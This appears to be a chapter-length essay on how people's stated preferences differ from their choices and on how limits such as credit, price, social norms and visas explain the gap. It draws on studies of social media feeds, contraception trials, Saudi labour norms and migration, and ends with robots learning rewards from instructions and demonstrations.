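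The five holidays are harder to judge. The household may have given in to temptation, or the holiday may have been what it wanted all along. Its regret supports the first reading, but regret is another statement, so it won't persuade someone who distrusts statements. Calling the holiday a temptation assumes that the household's calmer judgement has more authority than its choice. Many people would accept that assumption, but the purchase record can't justify it.

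Scoring the survey by how often people did what they said would understate its value. Ten matches out of 40 give a score of 25%, which might lead a researcher to ignore such questions in future. But a survey with a perfect score would have repeated what the purchase records already showed. The 18 refused households count as errors in this score, even though ownership alone could not have revealed them.

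Using the score as a correction does no better if the limit changes. In a similar town, 40 carless households again say they want a car, but the lender there turns nobody away. Multiplying 40 by 25% predicts that ten households will buy a car, but 28 will if they are otherwise like those in the first town.

Psychologists call the difference between what people intend to do and what they do the *intention–behaviour gap*. Much of their evidence concerns health, such as people who intend to exercise or go for a screening test and then don't. Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran called such people *inclined abstainers*. They may be lazy, or they may have to work when the clinic is open. In a 2006 review of experiments, Thomas Webb and Sheeran found that changing people's intentions also changed their behaviour, but by a smaller amount, and that intentions had less effect when people had little control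 over the behaviour. This is what one would expect if limits produce part of the gap.

### What people say they want in a partner

Who people marry is poor evidence of what they find attractive, because they can only marry someone who is willing to marry them. A man who says he wants a witty wife but marries a woman who isn't witty may have been wrong about his tastes, or witty women may have turned him down.

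Speed dating removes part of this problem, since participants meet a series of people for a few minutes each and can say yes to any of them. In a 2008 study, the psychologists Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel asked students before such an event how much they valued looks and earning prospects in a partner. The men put more weight on looks and the women more on earning prospects. But these stated wants did little to predict whom each student liked in person, and the difference between men and women largely disappeared.

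Rejection can't explain that result, because researchers can measure whom a student liked whether or not the interest was mutual. Poor self-knowledge is a more likely cause. Participants in the experiments on renting homes did report accurately, but they were describing choices they had just made from a table, while the students were predicting how they would respond to a person in front of them.

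The choice set still imposes a kind of limit. If most of the students at an event have similar prospects, someone who cares a great deal about earnings has little chance to show it. People also cannot learn much about a stranger's future income in four minutes. The result is good evidence about first attraction between students, but weaker evidence about whom people would choose to live with.

### Posts that people read but say they don't want

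Social media companies rank posts mostly by predicted *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to reply to a post, share it or linger on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, call this ranking by revealed preference, because the algorithm treats engaging with a post as a sign of wanting it. They compared the posts the algorithm selected with what users said they wanted.

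In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. For each user, they collected the first ten posts in the ranked timeline and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user all of these posts in random order and asked, among other things, whether the user wanted to see posts like each one. The most recent posts served as a baseline, since some people choose to follow angry accounts.

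Users rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political posts. The ranked political posts expressed far more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.37). Twitter's earlier experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, so the ranking of political posts seems to have followed what people did rather than what they said they wanted.

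Careless answers are unlikely to explain the result. Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, and anyone clicking at random would have done it for both sets of posts, which would shrink the difference towards zero rather than reverse it. Poor foresight is not a good explanation either, because people judged posts they had just read.

The study can't separate temptation from answers meant to look good. People may stop at an angry post as they might slow down for a car crash, but would rather not have seen it. Or they may enjoy the anger and not like to admit it, even in an online survey. Both accounts predict low ratings and long visits. Researchers could help distinguish them by letting users set a filter in private and seeing whether they keep it on.

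The study also can't rule out a limit. Twitter users could switch to the chronological timeline, and many didn't. But switching removed the whole ranking, including its good selection of non-political posts, and no setting offered the ranked timeline without the angry politics. Someone who kept the ranked timeline may have been choosing the better of two bundles. Leaving the platform was a third option, but that can mean losing touch with everyone who stays, as in the collective traps described earlier.

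Treating engagement as a choice has a more basic problem. The algorithm assumes a speaker model for behaviour, in which a reply means "more of this", but a user who replies to insult a stranger is not asking for more posts like the stranger's. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users about 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithm's "For You" feed than posts that agreed with them, and that people were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. On that evidence, some of the gap comes from misreading behaviour, and neither the statements nor the behaviour need be dishonest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and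 Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that X showed more provocative content to self-described Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

People may also want things from a feed that no single click can express. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged their feeds as a whole, including the balance of perspectives. Someone who wants a third of their feed to be serious news can't show that by opening one article. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feed should promote. The resulting order had no correlation with the engagement-based order, so the engagement-based order could not be used to predict what they asked for, even by reversing it.

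A feed built from what users say they want also has faults. Milli and colleagues took each user's roughly 20 posts and kept the ten that the user most wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. If people who say they want less hostility mean less hostility towards themselves, a question about "posts like this" records that want correctly, even though it isn't an admirable one. Milli and colleagues point out that they had only about 20 posts per user, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, and that civil posts from the other side may have been rare among them. When they broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the bias towards the user's own side shrank.

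### Getting people to answer as if it counted

Researchers have three common ways to bring what people say they would pay closer to what they actually pay. *Cheap talk* is a short script that warns people, before they answer, that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay. A *certainty follow-up* asks people how sure they are of their answer, so that researchers can discount doubtful answers. *Consequentiality* means persuading people that their answers matter, for instance because a council will use them to make a decision. Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's analysis cheap talk reduced the gap by 41%, consequentiality by 95% and certainty follow-ups by 99%.

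Those figures are averages over very different studies, and the evidence on cheap talk is weaker than 41% suggests. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, examined 172 articles that printed their scripts. The original script described the bias and explained why it happens and why it matters. Only about a tenth of the scripts covered all three points, and another tenth covered none. Of the twelve articles that tested whether the script worked, three concluded that it did and four had mixed results.

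The standard for success is also open to question. In at least two of the three successful tests, people who read the script stated lower values than people who did not. But the script tells people that they are likely to overstate their values, so lower answers are unsurprising. To find out whether those answers are more accurate, a researcher also needs real payments. Moser and colleagues included real payments in a study of apples and found that the script removed only part of the bias. Xhakollari and colleagues count that study among the mixed results.

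Certainty questions can exclude households that want something but doubt they can get it. Suppose the interviewer asks the 40 households how sure they are, from 0 to 10, that they will buy a car within a year, and counts only those who answer 8 or more. A household that badly wants a car but expects the bank to refuse it a loan will answer 2. The corrected survey may predict purchases very well because it leaves out the same people that the bank does. It would be better to ask separately how sure the household is that it wants a car and how sure it is that it could get one. Only the first answer should affect how much the researcher trusts the stated want.

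Researchers can give people a reason to answer truthfully by holding them to their answers. Schmidt and Bijmolt describe a lottery in which a person states the most they would pay and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated sum, the person must buy at the price drawn. Otherwise there is no sale. Suppose a bicycle lamp is worth £20 to someone. If she says £30 and the price drawn is £25, she has to pay £5 more than it is worth to her. If she says £10 and the price drawn is £15, she misses a bargain. She does best by saying £20, because her answer affects whether she buys but not the price she pays.

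But if she has only £12 to spare, she can't say £20. Because the lottery makes her answer depend on her budget, it reliably measures what she would pay in her circumstances, which is what a shopkeeper needs. The hypothetical question left her budget out, which was part of its appeal for anyone trying to tell wants from limits.

### Learning the correction from cases where both are known

The economist Douglas Bernheim and his co-authors proposed accepting that statements are biased and measuring the bias. They collect several kinds of answers about many goods, such as ratings and hypothetical choices, and observe real purchases for some of those goods. They use these to estimate how answers relate to purchases, then predict purchases of the other goods from the answers alone. The method can handle any amount of overstatement, as long as people overstate predictably. If 60% of people say they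 would buy a new snack, and in the past half of the people who said they would buy a snack did so, the prediction is 30%.

The correction is accurate only to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones. The 25% rule for cars failed in the second town because the lender there behaved differently, even though the households talked the same way. A calibrated statement predicts what people will do under limits like those in the data, so it can't show what they would do without those limits.

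Calibrating a survey question by checking that its answers correlate with choices is also risky. In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) analysed about 13,000 people who had rated themselves on traits such as patience and willingness to take risks, and had also made real-money choices designed to measure the same traits. The two measures correlated only weakly, even after allowing for noise in both. People's self-rated willingness to take risks correlated more strongly with how generously they shared money than with the risks they took.

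Chapman and colleagues show that even a strong correlation would not have been enough, because a self-rating can have a correlation of 0.9 with real choices and still give the wrong answer about how those choices relate to a third variable, such as income. In their example, people who choose more risk have higher incomes (a correlation of 0.22), while people who rate themselves as more willing to take risks have lower ones (−0.22). This can happen when the small part of the rating that is unrelated to real choices is strongly correlated with income. In real ratings, that part may include a habit of picking 0, 5 or 10 on the scale, which was more common among people who did worse on tests of cognitive ability. But they picked such values about as often in the money tasks, which Chapman and colleagues treat as the standard by convention. The low correlations show that the two measures differ,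 but attributing the error to the self-ratings rests only on that convention.

### One model for both kinds of choice

Transport researchers often have both travel records and a survey about imaginary journeys. In 1990 Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed fitting one model to both, assuming that people make the same trade-offs in each but that the two sources contain different amounts of noise. Noise here means anything the researcher hasn't measured that affects a choice, such as rain or a lift from a neighbour. Haghani and colleagues note that records of real choices usually contain more noise, because a survey describes only a few features and holds the rest constant.

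Let V(j) be the value of option j based on its measured features, with a weight β for each feature. In a standard model, the probability of actually choosing j is

P(actual choice is j) = exp[V(j) + α(j)] / Σ exp[V(i) + α(i)]

and the probability of choosing j in the survey is

P(stated choice is j) = exp{μ[V(j) + γ(j)]} / Σ exp{μ[V(i) + γ(i)]}

The sums run over the options available in each case. The constants α and γ cover whatever makes an option more or less popular than its measured features would suggest. The scale parameter μ is above 1 if survey choices are less noisy than real ones. Treating the choices as independent once these numbers are fixed, the joint likelihood is the product of all the probabilities:

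L(β, α, γ, μ) = Π P(actual choices) × Π P(stated choices)

The researcher looks for the values that make L as large as possible.

| Parameter | Meaning | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| α | Extra popularity of an option in real life | Actual choices |
| γ | Extra popularity in the survey, including a tendency to say yes | Stated choices, once μ is known |
| β | Weights on features such as time and cost | Both, with stated choices supplying weights that real life leaves unclear |
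| μ | How much less noisy the stated choices are | The size of the same weight in both sources |

Suppose travel records give a weight of −0.04 per minute of travel but none for cost, because longer journeys always cost more. In the survey, time and cost vary separately, and the weights are −0.08 per minute and −0.40 per pound. The weight on time is twice as large in the survey, so μ is 2, and the real-life weight on cost should be half the survey's, or −0.20 per pound. Travellers would then pay 20p to save a minute (0.04 / 0.20 = £0.20). The survey alone gives the same figure, because μ cancels out when one weight is divided by another.

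A difference in noise between survey answers and real choices affects forecasts. If travellers are evenly split between bus and car and the bus becomes ten minutes faster, the corrected weight on time gives a forecast of 60% taking the bus, while the uncorrected survey weight gives 69%. When researchers can estimate two or more weights from both sources, they can also test the assumption that the sources differ only in noise. If the weight on time is twice as large in the survey but the weight on comfort is five times as large, a difference in noise can't explain both, and people are probably making different trade-offs in the survey.

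The usual version of the model still counts limits as wants. If few travellers drive because many have no car, the model gives the car a low α, as if people disliked cars for some unmeasured reason. The survey answers can't correct this α, because the model uses a separate constant for the car in the survey data.

Putting the choice sets back into the model deals with this, but the model must then sum over the sets each person might have had when making their actual choices, as in the earlier formula. The survey choices don't need this sum because the researcher fixed the set. In the imaginary town, 40% of households own a car. Suppose 80% choose one in a survey that offers every household a car on the terms that owners face. Assuming survey choices are as noisy as real ones and have no yes-bias, 80% of households would own a car if they could, so the share able to have one is 0.4 / 0.8,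 or 50%.

If survey choices are less noisy than real ones, with μ = 2, the same 80% in the survey corresponds to 67% in real life, and the estimated share of households able to have a car rises to 60%. If the noise is the same but a yes-bias turned a true 70% into 80%, the share would be 57%. The estimate of how many people are limited therefore depends on μ and γ, and ownership figures for the whole town can't determine either one.

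It would help to study households that could certainly have a car, such as well-off ones with a licensed driver. Any difference between their survey answers and whether they own a car must come from noise or bias, because no limit is stopping them. A researcher could then use their μ and γ for everyone else. This assumes that poorer households answer surveys the same way, although they have had less practice deciding whether to buy a car and have more reason to be embarrassed about not having one.

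## What people do when the limit is lifted

Well-off households can show how people answer when nothing is stopping them, but not whether a poorer household that says it can't afford a car would buy one if it had the money. The most direct way to find out is to lend it the money. Households that ordinarily get loans probably differ from those that don't, so researchers have to assign the loans at random.

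Suppose that in a larger town 200 carless households say they cannot afford a car and another 200 say they do not want one. A researcher offers a loan to a random half of each group and counts the cars a year later.

| What the household said | Bought a car, of 100 offered a loan | Bought a car, of 100 not offered one | Purchases the loan caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We cannot afford one" | 45 | 5 | 40 |
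| "We do not want one" | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The researcher included households without an offer because a few households would have bought a car anyway, perhaps after a pay rise. The loan caused 40 purchases among those who blamed money and two among those who did not, so the answers were a good guide to who needed a loan. If it had caused 20 purchases in each group, the loan would still have worked, but the researcher could not have used the answers to predict whom it would help.

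Failure is harder to interpret. After a year, 55 of the households that blamed money and were offered a loan still have no car. Some may never have wanted one. But suppose 30 of them do want a car and have nobody with a driving licence. With each term equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't,

buys a car = wants one × has the money × has a driver

Changing one term from 0 to 1 makes no difference while another is still 0. Neither a loan nor free driving lessons alone would lead these 30 households to buy a car, but both together would raise the number of buyers from 45 to 75. A researcher who tested each limit separately could wrongly conclude that these households didn't want a car.

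Even when households do buy cars after being offered a loan, a lack of credit may not have been what stopped them before. If the loan is unusually cheap, some may buy a car they would not have wanted on ordinary terms, and an enthusiastic lender may persuade others.

### What "unmet need" measures

Family-planning programmes have long relied on a measure called *unmet need*, which combines what women say with what they do. A woman has an unmet need for contraception if she says she doesn't want a child soon and she isn't using a modern method. *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2024) reports that this describes 20 to 40% of women in low-income countries. Governments and donors have often taken it as a sign that many women would have fewer children if contraception were easier to get.

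A woman who wants no baby this year may not want contraception either, though the name suggests that something is keeping her from it. The questions behind the name are about children and current use, not about whether she wants contraception. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Family Planning Mass Media Campaign in Burkina Faso* lists other possible reasons for not using contraception, including lack of information, worries about side effects and the mistaken belief that modern methods cause infertility. A woman who disliked the side effects of an injection has a reason not to want another, while one who wrongly fears infertility might want the injection if she knew more. A lower price would not necessarily lead either of them to use it.

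### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

Dupas and her colleagues tested the effect of price among 14,545 households in 499 villages in rural Burkina Faso. They recruited married women aged 17 to 35 who were not knowingly pregnant and had no baby under six months old. In 2018, 38% of the women had an unmet need, and 41% said they could not afford contraception if they ever wanted to use it. This was believable because an implant, the most popular method, cost about $5 to insert, and half of the rural population lived on $250 a year or less.

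Women near 50 randomly chosen health centres received vouchers that made contraception free for three years. Women near another 50 received vouchers for a 10% discount, which kept prices close to normal.

| Outcome over three years | With the 10% discount | Change when free (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave birth, all women | 62.3% | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| Gave birth, women with an unmet need | 66.2% | −1.1 | 1.5 |
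| Gave birth, women who said they could not afford contraception | 61.6% | −2.5 | 1.7 |
| Used medical contraception, all women | 53.1% | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Redeemed a voucher, all women | 14.2% | +3.2 | 1.0 |

Only the rise in redeemed vouchers is too large to put down to chance. Since contraceptive use did not rise with it, Dupas and colleagues conclude that the free vouchers mostly went to women who would have used contraception anyway. A researcher who counted only vouchers would have thought the lower price was bringing in new users.

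J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso* reports that free contraception had no effect, even among women who had said they could not afford it. That claim is slightly too strong for births, because the usual margin of error runs from a fall of about 5.8 points to a rise of 0.8. But these women's use of contraception barely changed, so a large effect on births is unlikely.

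The women may still have told the truth about money. They were asked whether they could afford contraception *if they wanted it*, and a woman who doesn't want it can truthfully say no, like the households that neither wanted a car nor could have one. The stated wish behind "unmet need" also covered only two years, while the trial counted births over three, so a woman who wanted to wait two years and had a baby in the third did what she had said she wanted.

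About 20% of the women gave birth within nine months, so they must have been pregnant already when the vouchers arrived. Free contraception could therefore have affected only about 42 percentage points of the 62% birth rate. The estimated fall of 1.7 points is 4% of those 42 points, and the largest fall within the margin of error, 4.1 points, is about 10%. Relative to the births the vouchers could have prevented, the effect could be somewhat bigger than "negligible" suggests.

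### Other limits in the same villages

Dupas and her colleagues knew that price might not be the limit that mattered, so they also tried to remove others. Some villages held public debates about family size and contraception, or watched a film of such debates, and then voted and heard the result. Some households received figures on child mortality. On average, women thought that about 20% of children died before age five, but the true figure was between 10 and 11%. Parents who expect to lose children may have more to compensate.

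The mortality figures, debates and film did not change birth rates, with or without free contraception. But the figures also did not change what people believed about mortality, and the debates and film did not change what they believed about their neighbours' views. These parts of the trial therefore can't show what women would have done if their beliefs had changed.

Distance may have been another limit. Among women living within two kilometres of a health centre, free vouchers raised the use of contraception by 6.4 points. But the researchers tested many groups, and after they adjusted for that, the rise could easily have been due to chance. Husbands can also be an obstacle. *Can We Talk in Private (About Family Planning)?* (Ashraf, Field and Lee, 2016) found that women in Zambia were more likely to take up contraception if they received a voucher in private than if their husbands were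 involved. In Burkina Faso, though, free contraception made no clear difference to births even when both the woman and her husband had said they didn't want a child in the next two years.

Dupas and colleagues conclude that birth rates are high mainly because people want many children. On average, women said they wanted six children and men said nine, and 92% of the women wanted at least one more.

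Even so, a limit may explain the want itself. Eighty-one percent of women said they could not cope in old age without their children's support. If that is why they want six children, a pension might change the number they want, although free contraception did not. Dupas and her colleagues similarly expect that reducing poverty and extending the social safety net would do more to lower birth rates.

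### Contraception vouchers in Michigan

A U.S. trial seemed to give the opposite result. Bailey, Brito Rebolledo and colleagues (2025), in *Does Increasing Financial Access to Contraception in the U.S. Reduce Undesired Pregnancies?*, recruited women aged 18 to 35 in the waiting rooms of 13 Planned Parenthood clinics in Michigan. All were able to become pregnant, did not want to in the next year, and faced some charge for contraception. The researchers randomly assigned 4,192 women to receive a voucher or not, and analysed 3,172 who answered a survey two years later. The voucher lasted 100 days and made contraception free or much cheaper. Without it, some methods cost an uninsured woman over $1,000.

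| Outcome | Change among women who used the voucher (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Bought any contraception within 100 days | +25 |
| Chose an implant or a coil within 100 days | +12 |
| Pregnancy within 26 months | −3.3 |
| Abortion within 26 months | −2.1 |
| Birth within 26 months | No statistically clear change |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from Burkina Faso, which are averages over all the women who received an offer, including the great majority who never used it. Suppose 1,000 women receive vouchers, 200 use them, and this prevents 20 pregnancies. The pregnancy rate falls by two percentage points among all the women offered a voucher and by ten percentage points among those who used one.

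In Burkina Faso, about 17% of women redeemed a free voucher. If the vouchers affected only those women, the average fall of 1.7 points in births implies a fall of nearly ten points among users, with a margin of error from a fall of 24 points to a rise of four. This estimate is too imprecise to conflict with a fall of 3.3 points in pregnancies.

The clearer difference is in contraceptive use. *How Costs Limit Contraceptive Use among Low-Income Women in the U.S.*, an earlier paper on the Michigan trial, reports that the offer of free contraception came with a 40% increase in the use of any method, averaged over everyone offered a voucher. There was no increase in Burkina Faso. However, the Michigan researchers measured use by purchases at Planned Parenthood, so a woman who had bought her pills elsewhere would look like a new user. The fall in pregnancies suggests that much of the increase was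 real.

That fall is less certain than the rise in purchases. Bailey and colleagues say it was critical to let the voucher's uptake vary between clinics, kinds of patient and phases of the trial, and their analysis of pregnancies departs in some respects from the plan they had registered. The estimated fall also depends on clinic records, because the survey picked up 95% of the births in state records but missed 46% of the abortions in Planned Parenthood's records. From the survey alone, the estimated effect on abortions would have been a third as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. What people say can therefore be a poor measure of a trial's result, as well as of what they wanted beforehand.

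Both trials measured births, and neither found a clear effect on them. Bailey, Brito and colleagues (2026) call their result for births inconclusive in *Does Increasing Financial Access to Contraception in the U.S. Reduce Unintended Pregnancies?*, a revised version of the paper.

The effects on contraception probably differed because the women who took part were different. The women in Michigan had said they did not want to become pregnant and had come to a clinic, many of them for contraception, so they had already dealt with distance and probably with most doubts about medical care. The women in Burkina Faso were at home, and nearly a third refused the voucher. Those with an unmet need had expressed a wish similar to that of the women in Michigan, yet free contraception still made little difference. Apparently, wanting no child soon was not enough for free contraception to have much effect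 without some sign that the women wanted contraception.

Prices differed as well. A $5 implant was expensive for a village household in Burkina Faso, but many could perhaps find the money if they badly wanted one. In Michigan, few uninsured women on low incomes could find $1,000, though cheaper methods were available. The Michigan voucher therefore let many women change to a better method, while the one in Burkina Faso mostly saved users a small payment.

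### What Saudi men thought other men believed

A limit that exists only in people's minds can be much easier to remove. In 2017 few married women in Saudi Arabia worked outside the home, and husbands commonly had the final say. A husband who approved might still keep his wife at home if he expected other men to think badly of him.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

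The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who had not seen the figure, 23% chose the service, compared with about 32% of those who had. The increase came entirely from men who had guessed too low, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%.

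The effect was just as large among men who had already said they approved. For them, the most natural explanation is that hearing most men approve removed a perceived limit. The news might also have persuaded some opponents, which would have changed their wants instead.

The researchers telephoned the men again three to five months later. Of the men who had seen the figure, 16% had wives who had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of those who had not seen it. For interviews, the shares were 6% and 1%. Wives of men who had seen the figure were also slightly more likely to have such a job, but that difference could have been chance. These men still believed that more of their neighbours approved, unlike the villagers in Burkina Faso, whose beliefs the debates had not changed.

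The first answer, 87%, might have been what the men thought a researcher wanted to hear. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this with a *list experiment* in a separate national survey of about 1,500 men. Each man saw a list of statements and said only how many he agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. Half the men had an extra statement on their list, about women working outside the home. These men agreed with 0.8 more statements on average, which implies that 80% agreed with the extra one. When the researchers asked directly, 82% agreed, so there is little sign that men were hiding disapproval.

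Even after learning the true figure, about two-thirds of the men in Riyadh took the gift card. A man can agree that women should be *allowed* to work without wanting his own wife to do so, and some of the wives may not have wanted a job. *A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) surveyed 477 students at a Saudi university, who also underestimated support for women's work. But 86% of the men and 77% of the women agreed that family life suffers when a mother works full time. Correcting the students' beliefs about that support did not make them less worried about families, and on one related question it made their views less favourable.

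The experiment in Riyadh measured husbands' choices. In another, a survey company approached about 300 women who had shown interest in telephone work from home and offered them 20% more pay to interview people in shopping malls instead. It told a random group of the women that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. That raised the share choosing the malls from 18% to about 33%, and the share who turned up to work there from 15% to about 26%. The women whose choice changed had evidently wanted the better-paid job but expected disapproval, or expected their husbands to fear it.

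### Working after a lottery win

Somebody who goes to work may enjoy it or may just need the pay. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to separate the two by asking workers whether they would keep working if they had enough money to live comfortably without a job. Most Americans say they would. Lottery wins occasionally remove the need for pay in real life, and they happen by chance.

Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao surveyed past American lottery winners for a 2004 article and found that most had kept working, especially those who considered work central to their lives. But the winners described their attitude to work after they had won, and someone who has already quit may decide that work never mattered much.

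The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most prizes are not large enough to retire on. A £60,000 prize is only two years' pay for someone who earns £30,000 a year, so staying in work after winning it does not show that they love the job. A fair test needs winners whose prize would support them for life, and there are few such winners.

A yes-or-no question also misses people who keep working but work less. Suppose 100 people work 40 hours a week, and after a large win 75 of them keep working, for an average of 30 hours. Only a quarter have quit, but total hours have fallen by 44%, from 4,000 to 2,250. Economists usually study earnings, which reflect both quitting and cutting hours. In 2017, David Cesarini and colleagues found that winning the lottery in Sweden reduced earnings modestly, but for a long time. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues later found a larger response in American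 tax records.

It would also help to know whether individuals did what they had said they would, which matching totals cannot show. If 70% of workers say they would keep working after a lottery win and 70% of winners do, 58% of individuals would match by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), even if their answers had no connection with what they did. To check, researchers would have to ask a great many lottery players before the draw, because so few will win.

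### People who would like to move abroad

The polling company Gallup asks people around the world whether they would like to move permanently to another country if they had the opportunity. In the early 2020s, about one adult in six said yes. Only a small fraction of those who say yes leave in any year, and fewer than one person in 25 lives outside their country of birth.

Some of this difference is probably hypothetical bias, since people can tell an interviewer they would like to live in Canada without having to move there. But many people who would go cannot get a visa or pay for the journey. In 2002 the migration researcher Jørgen Carling, writing about Cape Verde, separated the wish to migrate from the ability to do so. He used the term *involuntary immobility* for people who want to leave but cannot, to distinguish them from people who stay because they prefer to. Kerilyn Schewel later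 added *acquiescent immobility*, for people who neither want to leave nor are able to.

| | Able to leave | Not able to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to leave | Mobility | Involuntary immobility |
| Does not want to leave | Voluntary immobility | Acquiescent immobility |

These are the same four cells as for the households and their cars. Everyone in the bottom row would answer no to Gallup's question, including anyone who stopped wanting to leave because of their limits.

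Governments sometimes distribute visas by lottery, which lifts the legal limit for a random group. In 2013 a very large number of men in Bangladesh applied for a lottery that offered temporary work in Malaysia. Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak and colleagues followed some applicants and found that most winners went abroad, while most losers did not. For these men, permission to work abroad had clearly been an important limit.

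Lottery applicants, though, had already done more than answer a question. Suppose 100 people tell Gallup that they would like to move, ten of them apply for a visa lottery, five win and four go. Four-fifths of the winners went, but we can't tell from this how many of the 90 who never applied would go if they were offered a visa. Some may not have been serious, and others may have been unable to pay the fare or leave a sick parent. The Malaysian jobs were also temporary, whereas Gallup asks about moving permanently.

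Lacking a visa may also be only one of several limits. New Zealand holds visa ballots for people from Samoa and Tonga, but winners need a job offer before they can settle there. Someone who wins and stays at home may have changed their mind or failed to find an employer, so a researcher would still have to ask which.

The table sets what people said in each of these cases beside what happened when the limit was lifted.

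| Statement | Limit removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Women in Burkina Faso who used no modern contraception said they did not want a child within two years | Price of contraception | No clear change in births or contraceptive use |
| Women in Burkina Faso said they could not afford contraception if they wanted it | Price of contraception | Births 2.5 points lower, which could be chance, and hardly any change in contraceptive use |
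| Clinic patients in Michigan said they did not want to become pregnant within a year | All or most of the price of contraception | More and better contraception, fewer pregnancies and abortions, no clear change in births |
| Saudi men said women should be allowed to work outside the home | Mistaken belief that fewer other men agreed | Sign-ups for a job service rose from 23% to about 32%, and more wives applied for jobs, with no clear change in employment |
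| Workers said they would go on working without needing the money | Need for pay, though only very large prizes remove it completely | Most winners kept working, but on average winners earned less |
| People said they would like to move abroad if they had the opportunity | Lack of a visa, for applicants who won a lottery | Most winners in the Bangladeshi lottery went, but people who never applied remain untested |

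## Machines that combine statements with behaviour

A household robot usually has to decide how to help before anyone has tested what a person does when a limit is removed. But it can watch people and listen to them, and engineers have built several systems that do both. Most use language to work out which of many possible wants explains a person's behaviour.

These systems rely on *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), in which a computer infers a reward function from behaviour. The behaviour is often a *demonstration*, in which a person shows the robot how to do a task, for example by guiding its arm. Suppose somebody guides an arm carrying a mug of coffee in a wide curve around a laptop. They may want to protect the laptop or bring the mug closer to a person sitting nearby, or they may just like curved paths. More demonstrations would help separate these explanations, but giving them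 takes time, and a short instruction might be enough.

### Adding an instruction to a demonstration

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". Its reward function r(s | ℓ) scores a state s of the scene, given the instruction ℓ. As in the formula for human signals, the system assumes that people are more likely to choose a path with a higher total reward. When there are only a few demonstrations, many reward functions fit them well, including some that depend on coincidences. If the person sat on the left in every demonstration, the system might learn a reward function that depends on where people sit.

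To prevent this, the system uses a language model to identify which features of the scene matter for the instruction. The scene is described by nineteen numbers, including the position and angle of the robot's hand and the positions of the laptop and the person. The language model returns a *mask*, which has a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each one that doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has 1s for the positions of the hand and the laptop and 0s for everything else.

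The system then changes each irrelevant number at random and checks whether the reward changes. It adds up these changes in a *masking loss*:

L(mask) = Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j changed | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

For example, if moving the person raises the reward from 5 to 7, the loss grows by 2. Moving the laptop adds nothing, because its mⱼ is 1. The system looks for the reward function that minimises

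L(demonstrations) + λ × L(mask)

where L(demonstrations) measures how badly the reward function explains the paths people chose, and λ sets the weight of the mask. A mistake in the mask therefore makes it costly for the system to use a relevant feature, but not impossible. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the irrelevant numbers altogether, which worked poorly when the language model had made the masks.

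An instruction can be vague too. If the person says only "Stay away", the system gives a language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. The model generates clearer instructions that would explain the difference between the two paths. If the demonstrated path curves away from the table, it might generate "Stay away from the table". When several of these instructions fit, the system trains on all of them.

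### Results with simulated people and a real arm

Hwang and colleagues tested the system on simulated people whose wants concerned five features, such as the mug's distance from the laptop and its angle. Each simulated person could favour a feature, dislike it or be indifferent, which allows 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding indifference to all five. In the main test, they trained the system on 40 of these preferences and then briefly on 30 others. They measured how often the learned reward function picked the better of two new paths.

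Masked IRL did up to 15% better than an earlier method that used the instruction without a mask, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. The paper gives 4.7 as a maximum in one place and apparently as an average in another, so the figure is a rough guide.

For vague instructions, the researchers used six simple preferences, and the language model found the right meaning 76.4% of the time. They also checked the masks:

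| Instruction | Features marked relevant that really were | Relevant features that the mask included |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant features but also a few relevant ones, although Hwang and colleagues say that it improved every measure. The reward functions trained on clarified instructions also had some advantage, because the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

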